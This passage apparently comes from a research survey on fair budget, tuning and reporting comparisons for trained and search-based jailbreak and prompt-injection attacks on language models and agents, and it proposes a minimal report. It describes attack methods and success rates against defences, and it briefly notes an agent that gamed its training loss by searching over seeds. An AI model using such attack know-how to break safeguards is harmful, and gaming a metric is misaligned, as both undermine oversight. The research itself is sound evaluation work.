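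The 260 calls don't include GPT-4o-mini's judgements, but both searches use that model, so the omission doesn't obviously favour AutoInject. A comparison with RL-Hammer, which trains one attacker for many tasks, is less even. Chen and colleagues reused finished AutoInject suffixes on new tasks and succeeded 48.3% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 25.0% for RL-Hammer. They give the budgets as at most 260 calls per suffix for AutoInject and 3,900 for RL-Hammer. But they took the suffixes from five banking pairs on which AutoInject had done best. If they found those five by attacking all 144 banking pairs, that took up to 37,440 calls. RL-Hammer's budget was also far below the one in Wen and colleagues' original schedule.

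### Tuning

AutoInject and the two searches had the same number of calls per pair but different amounts of tuning. For the two small open models, the team raised AutoInject's training iterations from 5 to 32 and cut the penalty for drifting from the original model to a tenth, after finding that stable training required more cautious settings. It doesn't state how many settings it tried. The team tried four replacement rates for random replacement on the 144 banking pairs. It didn't tune evolutionary search, as in the original study. Testing the four rates could have taken about 150,000 calls to each target, none of which count towards the 260 calls per pair.

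Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way of reporting tuning for language-processing models that would also suit attacks. Researchers try settings at random, record each validation score, and plot the best score they would expect after n trials:

expected best of n = the sum over all scores v of v × [P(score ≤ v)^n − P(score < v)^n]

The formula works because the best of n trials is at most v only if every trial is at most v. If an attack's success rate is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the settings, and each rate is equally likely, the expected best is 50% after one trial, 62.5% after two and 79% after ten. A team that tries ten settings for its own attack and one for a rival's would report an average lead of 29 percentage points, even if the two attacks were identical.

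In one of the experiments by Dodge and colleagues, a simple classifier beat a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, and lost when each had more. In another, matching the published score of a question-answering model took 55 trials, or about 18 days on a GPU. They also checked 50 conference papers from 2018 and found that only 10% gave the number of trials. The formula assumes that trials are independent random draws, so it doesn't apply to settings that someone adjusted by hand after looking at earlier results. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) states the same assumption in its analysis of the method.

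A comparison with unequal tuning is still informative if the less-tuned method wins, because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, tuning it further wouldn't change the conclusion. If the other method wins, its lead could come from the method itself or from the extra tuning.

*Claudini* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write better versions of gradient-based attacks such as GCG. It gives each of 25 existing attacks 100 tuning trials with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, and lets Claude Opus 4.6 test 100 variants of its own. Every trial has the same FLOPs limit. The score is a loss that falls as the target becomes more likely to produce a required string of random tokens. On held-out strings, tuning alone reduced the loss of the strongest existing attack from 4.02 to 2.45, while the agent's best attack reached 0.26. The agent's best attack also succeeded on all 50 test cases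 against Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 82% for the best tuned attack.

The comparison was not fully equal even with equal numbers of trials, because the agent could read the code and results of 33 earlier attacks. When it started with only GCG, its best training loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The trial count also excludes the compute the agent used to read results and write code. Against the safety filter GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the agent's best attack succeeded on 80% of requests and the best existing attack on 48%, but *Claudini* describes no tuning of the existing attacks for that test. The paper warns that comparisons with untuned default settings can overstate what a new attack contributes.

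Default settings can be especially unsuitable when researchers shorten an attack to match budgets. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gives every method 300 iterations, although three of its baselines normally run for 500, 1,000 and 2,000. It adjusts the noise in one of them but otherwise keeps their settings. A search designed to explore for 2,000 steps may still be exploring at step 300. A few tuning trials at the shorter length would show whether different settings help.

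Whether to count the compute used for tuning depends on which model the team tuned the attack on. If a team tunes an attack on other models and then uses the same settings everywhere, the tuning is like the work of inventing the attack. Researchers should report that compute, but there's little reason to add it to each new test. Tuning on the target under test is part of attacking that target, so it belongs in T. Failed trials needn't count as full runs if the team stopped them early. Timm and colleagues' estimate of what a jailbreak costs to find assumes that the attacker screens each candidate on a small sample, such as eight requests in each area of harm, before testing it further.

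### Starting advantages

Hand-written material can also give an attacker a head start, such as the injections that Shah and colleagues put in their attacker's prompt. AutoInject places each suffix after a fixed message, which the paper's appendix gives as AgentDojo's "Important Instructions" template. That template alone succeeded on 23.6% of pairs against Gemini-2.5-flash, compared with 58.0% for the full attack. AutoInject's attacker prompt also contains example suffixes that Claude wrote. A single suffix succeeded on 70 of the 949 pairs, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its unusual wording came from those examples.

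Copying a public template takes almost no effort, so it would be odd to count the hours someone once spent writing it. It's more useful to give every attack the same material and to include an untrained attacker that also has it. On GPT-4.1-nano, AutoInject with frozen weights succeeded on 88.3% of banking pairs, and training raised this to 97.7%. Most of the success on that target therefore came from the starting material and repeated tries.

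Knowing how the defence worked also made Nasr and colleagues' search against MELON more successful, without using any more queries. Attackers can often learn how a defence works, so a test should normally give all of them that information.

Earlier training on other targets, as in the staged runs of Yin and colleagues, is easier to count because it is measured in the same units as the final stage. A team that trained the earlier stages itself should add them to T and spread the total over all the requests and targets on which it uses the attacker. If the attacker can be downloaded, an adversary can get it with almost no compute, and the researchers should state which attacker they started from.

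The choice of attacker model can matter more than any of these. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets with four attacks, including PAIR and TAP. They first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that these models wouldn't refuse. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests. The attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success against a given target fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

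They define the capability gap as logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Across the targets, the median fitted relation is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

For a target that scores 60%, the formula predicts 10% success for an attacker that scores 40%, 31% for one that scores 60%, and 71% for one that scores 80%, even though all three could make the same number of target calls. Four early Llama models resisted attack much better than their scores suggest, so the formula is only a rough guide for any particular model.

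A new attack can seem better than an old one because it uses a newer attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its GPT-4 attacker. When they ran the attacks with the same models and query budget, PAIR and TAP did better overall, although Crescendo was stronger on some robust targets.

Giving every method the same small model may favor methods that learn through training. Evolutionary search relies on a model that can interpret earlier failures and propose changes, so it may have lost more when a 1.5-billion-parameter model replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger model probably contributed to the original results. Running both methods with a small and a large attacker would show whether the ranking depends on the model.

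Budgets in FLOPs or target calls leave out the compute used to train the attacker model originally, which is reasonable when anyone can download the model or rent access to it. A model's general ability is a weaker guide to its strength as an attacker when it has received special training. Panfilov and colleagues note that their formula may miss a weak model that has become a strong attacker this way. The 4-billion-parameter attacker that Yin and colleagues trained against GPT-5.6-Luna seems to be an example.

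### One frozen attacker or a new one for each defence

Shah and colleagues train a separate attacker for each of their 15 prompt-injection cells, which takes 288,000 target calls in total. Training one attacker and testing it on every cell would take 19,200 calls plus the test attempts, but it would measure something different.

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) train a defender and an attacker against each other to protect AI agents from prompt injection, then fine-tune the defender on examples of safe behaviour under attack. For their main results, they test every defender against one attacker from the joint training. The attacker's weights are frozen, but it can react to what the agent does during a task. Across 1,187 cases, it succeeded 41.3% of the time against the original model, 25.8% after the joint training and 0.2% after the fine-tuning.

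Using a single attacker prevents luck in separate attacker training runs from favouring one defence over another. However, it measures only how well each defence resists someone using a finished attacker, not someone who has practised on that defence. CoER also had an advantage in this test because the frozen attacker came from the same joint training that produced the attacks for the fine-tuning. The finished defender had therefore prepared for similar attackers, while most of the rival defences hadn't.

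The fine-tuning stopped nearly all of the frozen attacker's successes but made little difference against GPT-5.4, an outside attacker. On AgentLAB, another benchmark, GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could revise each failed attack once. It succeeded on 15.8% of 949 cases before the fine-tuning and 14.1% afterwards. The two benchmarks also have different attack goals, which may explain part of the gap in results.

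Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished defender and continued to train an attacker against it. Its success rate began at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% and then fell back. This is some evidence that the defence resists further training of that attacker, but the attacker had few successes to learn from. GPT-5.4's results suggest that a different starting point might have worked better. Testing more frozen attackers helps only if they differ enough. Six attackers from the project's own training runs all stayed below 0.5% against the finished defender.

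Retraining the attacker for each defence measures resistance to someone who prepares for that defence, which is closer to the worst case. It also takes more compute, and each result depends partly on chance in the training run. When compute is limited, researchers can test a frozen attacker on every defence first, then retrain only against the defences it didn't break, because the others have already failed.

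### Discarded runs, chosen checkpoints and repeated attempts

Researchers who train three attackers and report the best have used three training runs. Counting all three moves the break-even point against the 100-call search from 209 requests to 627. Cui and colleagues count all seven of their prompt searches but only one reinforcement-learning run, although they also report results for three other strengths of the drift penalty. If those runs were equally long, they would add about 16.7 billion tokens to the total of 6.34 billion. They should count if the team used them to choose the penalty strength, but not if it ran them afterwards to study its effect.

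Trying many random seeds can also make an attack look better than it is. In one *Claudini* run, the agent stopped finding real improvements and began to search over seeds and start each attack from the best earlier suffix. The training loss fell sharply, but the changes didn't help on held-out cases.

Results reported over several seeds don't always come from several training runs. Zhang and colleagues report CoER's 0.22% with a standard deviation of 0.13 points over three seeds, but all three tests used the same trained defender. The standard deviation therefore excludes any variation between training runs.

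Choosing the best checkpoint also takes compute. Testing 12 checkpoints with 8 attempts at each of 100 validation cases takes 9,600 target calls, half as many as the training schedule of Shah and colleagues uses. Researchers who choose the checkpoint on the final test cases avoid those calls but inflate the result. If all 12 checkpoints had a true success rate of 50% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 58% on 100 cases by luck.

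Repeated attempts at test time can matter more than extra training. Zhang and colleagues made eight attempts per case using four frozen attackers, and the attack success rate against CoER rose from 0.25% after the first attempt to 4.97% after all eight. Against a simpler defence, fine-tuned only on examples with fixed attacks, it rose from 15.0% to 23.0%. The simpler defence's failure rate was 59 times CoER's after one attempt, but less than five times CoER's after eight.

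Each of those attempts covers a whole task, during which the attacker may inject text several times. In a separate test on the undefended model, limiting the attacker to one injection per task reduced its success rate from 42.1% to 28.6%. A study that counts attempts should therefore also state how many injections each one allows.

Choosing among attempts before reporting a result also uses budget. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the model that scored its attempts. ASR@25 hardly changed, but when they counted only the top-scored attempt, success rose with the scoring model's ability. A study that generates 25 attempts and reports the best-scored one as ASR@1 should count all 25 target calls and the scoring model's compute in its budget.

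## What published comparisons report and what they should

To check whether two attacks had equal budgets, a reader needs the counts, the stopping rule, the tuning and the number of training runs. The table shows how fully three papers on attackers trained by reinforcement learning report these. "Stated" means that the paper gives the figure, "derivable" that a reader can work it out, and "absent" that the paper doesn't give it. The first column covers only the prompt-injection attackers.

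| Item | Shah and colleagues | AutoInject, Chen and colleagues | PISmith, Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | stated: 1,200 | unclear: 5 or about 32 per pair | derivable: 1,000 groups |
| Candidates | stated: 19,200 | stated: up to 260 per pair | stated: 15,000 |
| Target calls | stated | maximum stated, average absent | stated, for six methods |
| Compute or time | absent | stated: up to 1.5 hours per pair on one GPU | absent |
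| Tuning trials | absent | stated for one rival attack only | absent |
| Training seeds | absent | stated: one, or three in transfer tests | absent |
| Stopping rule | stated, but curves absent | stated: success or 260 calls | stated: ten passes, with a reward curve |
| Attempts per test case | stated: 8 | stated: the 260 training calls are the test | stated: 10 |
| Intervals over cases | stated | stated | absent |

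Readers can compare the three studies by target calls, but not by total compute. AutoInject's running time is useful for planning. At 1.5 hours per pair, attacking all 949 pairs in its benchmark could take about 1,400 hours. But most of that time is spent waiting for the target's replies, so it is a poor measure of how much computation the attack uses.

Even a detailed paper can leave it unclear how many updates or calls a method used. Chen and colleagues list five training iterations per pair in their main settings, but 260 calls in groups of eight would make about 32 updates. Their algorithm calls the feedback model for every candidate, but they describe one feedback call per group when discussing running time, so the number of feedback calls could be about 260 or about 33 per pair.

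Yin and colleagues plot the reward and the variety of the attacker's texts for both plain GRPO and their own method, PISmith. Such curves are worth publishing because they show that plain GRPO stopped exploring, which readers couldn't learn from the final success rate alone.

### Schedules that are hard to compare

The RL-Hammer attackers of Wen and colleagues try about five times as many candidates as the prompt-injection attackers of Shah and colleagues. But the RL-Hammer attackers train on batches of eight goals, so if each batch gives one update, they make only about 1,550 updates, compared with 1,200 for the prompt-injection attackers. A comparison that matched updates would therefore miss most of the difference in candidates tried.

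RL-Hammer's released configuration has a different budget from the one in its paper. The released configuration, which Ma and colleagues followed, has 20 passes with 32 candidates per goal in each, for a total of 640 candidates per goal. The paper has 40 passes and a total of 320 candidates per goal. Wang and colleagues used 20 passes, which could be half of the paper's schedule or all of the released one, depending on how many candidates they generated per goal in each pass. Reporting that an attack was "trained with the original settings" therefore isn't enough to identify its budget.

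Ma and colleagues also present budgets well, letting readers see which rankings depend on them. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith with the same number of candidates as their own search attack, then again at full published length, and marked both results on one plot. PISmith's full schedule used seven injection tasks, 40 user tasks, ten passes and 16 candidates per group, for a total of 44,800 candidates. At full length, both trained attackers improved against nearly every defence, PISmith by a large margin, but the search attack remained the strongest against eight defences.

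*Fair ASR* goes further for attacks that need no training, with a success rate at every number of target calls up to 100.

*Repeated runs* also need a clear description. *Heads of Security* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, gives RL-Hammer's success as a mean and standard error over five runs. As with CoER, readers need to know whether each run trained a new attacker or retested the same one. The paper also lists training success separately for the main target and the easy one, so readers can see failure on the main target even when the combined reward is high. Its attackers trained against GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort and against GPT-5.6-Luna at low effort. Any statement of the budget should include this setting because it affects how much the target thinks before it answers.

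### What a developer discloses

Developers can run much larger attacks than academic teams. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against a population of defender models that were learning at the same time. It describes the attacker's training compute as "on the same scale as some of our largest RL post-training runs". This indicates that the run was very large, but nobody outside OpenAI could use it to match another attack's compute.

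Their plots of success rate against the number of defender calls are more useful for comparison. In one experiment, an untrained attacker model either made independent attempts or used a tool to test and revise its attack. Revision succeeded more often at the same number of calls, and the gap widened as the number of calls increased. Equal calls may not mean equal compute here, because an attacker that revises must process a growing history of earlier attempts.

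GPT-Red's training also shows why reports should count candidates and target calls separately. The attacker can test several drafts on the defender before submitting one, and only the submitted attack determines the reward. If it tests ten drafts, one rewarded attack takes 11 defender calls. Wallace and colleagues often let the attacker see how likely the defender was to produce each token, and the testing tool can also return feedback from judge models. An outsider who sees only a final answer learns less from each call, so a report should also describe what a call returns.

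The size of the attacker used in safety training doesn't show how hard the finished model is to break. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, yet the small staged attacker in *Climbing the Hill* reached an ASR@10 of 93.8% on GPT-5.6-Luna.

### Noise that a matched budget doesn't remove

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, recommend comparing attacks either by their success rates at a fixed budget or by the budget each needs to reach a fixed success rate. If neither is fixed, a comparison is usually meaningful only when one attack is better on every measure. They also want papers to show how success rates change with compute, because most report a single setting, typically the one with the highest success rate the team's compute allowed.

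Small test sets also make comparisons unreliable. The team calculates that 75 successes in 150 cases give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. If two attacks each succeed about half the time on separate sets of that size, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points between them could easily be due to chance.

Running both attacks on the same cases can give a more sensitive comparison. Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject and a search that randomly replaces tokens against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AutoInject succeeded on 12.6% of about 144 pairs, and the search succeeded on 7.6%. The confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, but McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one attack succeeded and the other failed, gave a p-value of 0.016. An exact version of the test gives that value if AutoInject alone succeeded on seven pairs and the search alone succeeded on none.

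AutoInject trains a new attacker for each pair, so good and bad luck in training partly average out over the test, which doesn't happen when one attacker handles every case.

Software details can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of prompt format, token filter and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system message. Two papers could therefore report success rates 14 points apart for the same attack at the same budget.

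A judge is more likely to record a false success as the number of attempts grows. If it wrongly counts 0.5% of failed responses as successes, and the errors are independent, ten attempts produce at least one false success on 4.9% of requests where every attempt failed. With forty attempts, the number Shah and colleagues used in their jailbreak tests, the figure is 18.2%. In their results for Qwen3-8B with ACT, the judge counted none of the 3,400 attempts on held-out behaviours as a success, so its error rate on that model's responses was probably below 0.1%, though it could be higher on another model.

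Beyer and colleagues compared two judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between them depended on the attack and the model, varying by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks. They recommend using more than one judge and checking a sample of responses by hand, for example 100. This partly addresses the problem Chouldechova and colleagues raised, that two success rates may not measure the same thing.

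A comparison of defences also needs a measure of usefulness under attack, because a model that refuses everything would have a perfect robustness score. Shah and colleagues report how often the target did the user's task and ignored the injection in at least one of eight attempts. On GPT-OSS-20B, this happened in 39.8% of cases with ACT and 68.5% with BCT. ACT had the lower attack success rate, but a developer might still prefer BCT.

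### A minimal report

These problems suggest a short list of items that every comparison should include:

- **Counts.** Updates, candidates and target calls, with attacker calls and total compute where possible. Training, testing and tuning need separate figures, so that readers can spread them over their own number of requests.
- **Success at every budget.** A curve, or at least several points on it, since the ranking can change.
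- **The stopping rule and its evidence.** The curves behind the chosen length, the gain from the last doubling, and the number of training cases the attack never broke.
- **Uncertainty.** An interval over test cases, and a separate result for each training run.
- **Test conditions.** The judge, the response limit, the prompt format, the target's reasoning effort and the information returned by each call.

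Here is such a report for an invented comparison between a trained attacker and a search attack. Both attack the same defended model on the same 200 cases, with the same judge and test conditions. Each attack was run three times, and figures are averages over those runs unless the table gives all three.

| Item | Trained attacker | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 800 updates, groups of 16 | none |
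| Target calls per run, training | 12,800 | 0 |
| Target calls per run, testing | 8,800 | 9,800 |
| Attacker calls | one per target call | one per target call |
| Compute per run | 871,000 TFLOPs | 784,000 TFLOPs |
| Tuning, on another model | 4 settings, 12,800 calls | 4 settings, 12,000 calls |
| ASR@1 | 34% | 3% |
| ASR@10 | 52% | 31% |
| ASR@10 in each run | 44%, 53%, 59% | 30%, 31%, 32% |
| 95% interval over cases, ASR@10 | 45% to 59% | 25% to 38% |
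| ASR@50 | 58% | 55% |
| ASR@100 | 61% | 66% |
| ASR@100 in each run | 55%, 61%, 67% | 65%, 66%, 67% |
| Stopping rule in testing | success or 100 calls | success or 100 calls |
| Gain from doubling the training | 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 points | – |
| Training cases never broken | 9 of 100 | – |
| False successes in 100 checked by hand | 2 | 3 |

The trained attacker is better at ten calls, but the size of its lead is uncertain. With three runs of each attack, the 95% interval for the 21-point gap, based on the variation between runs, is roughly 3 to 39 points. Five runs of each with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 12 to 30 points.

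At 100 calls the search leads by five points, but the same calculation gives a range from a 20-point lead to a 10-point deficit. The search also gained 11 points between 50 and 100 calls, compared with three for the trained attacker, so a larger budget might give it a clear lead.

Another way to compare the two attacks is to fix the success rate. Suppose the full curves show that the trained attacker reaches 50% with a limit of 8 calls per request and the search with a limit of 35. Because both stop at the first success, they average about 5 and 23 calls. The trained attacker then uses nearly 18 fewer calls per request, which makes up for its 12,800 training calls after about 720 requests. Training is therefore the better choice for someone with 5,000 requests, but someone with only 50 should use the search.

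The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in target calls or compute. When training is included, the search makes fewer than half as many target calls as the trained attacker on the 200 test cases, but it uses only 10% less compute because its attacker model is larger.

### What the extra reporting costs

The usual objection to longer reports and larger tests is the resources they require. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per request, and that larger test sets would make it harder for small teams to take part. They also accept that a small test can be enough when the effect is large.

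Most of the minimal report requires no new runs. If a team kept its logs, it can recover the number of updates, candidates and calls, the reward curve, the cases that were never broken and the settings it tried. For open models, it can estimate FLOPs from token counts and model sizes. It needs only the stored results to compute intervals over cases and run paired tests.

Success at smaller budgets is also free. As with ASR@B, a log of the calls made on each pair would turn AutoInject's single result at 260 calls into a whole curve. For independent attempts, such as the eight injections per case of Shah and colleagues, a simple formula does the same. If c of n attempts on a case succeeded, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include a success is

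1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A case with two successes in eight attempts contributes 25% to ASR@1 and 79% to ASR@4. The formula doesn't suit attempts that build on each other, such as the rounds of a jailbreak session.

Some checks need a little more work but no further attacks. A team can run a second judge on stored responses, or read 100 of them. If it saved checkpoints during training, it can measure validation success at each one, which requires calls to the target model but no further training.

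Extra seeds, longer training and fair tuning of rival attacks require new runs. Training three times instead of once in each of the 15 prompt-injection cells of Shah and colleagues would add 576,000 training calls to the original 288,000. Repeating only the close comparisons would take fewer calls. Two more runs each for ACT and BCT on Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-OSS-20B, where the intervals nearly overlap, would add 153,600. The doubling check could be limited to the same cells.

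When a run is too expensive, researchers can state what they left out. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family. They instead tested their finished Terra attacker on Sol, where its ASR@10 was 7.3%. They present this result as a sign that further training could work, not as a measure of Sol's robustness. The attacker that reached 45.0% on Terra started from a similar 6.1%.
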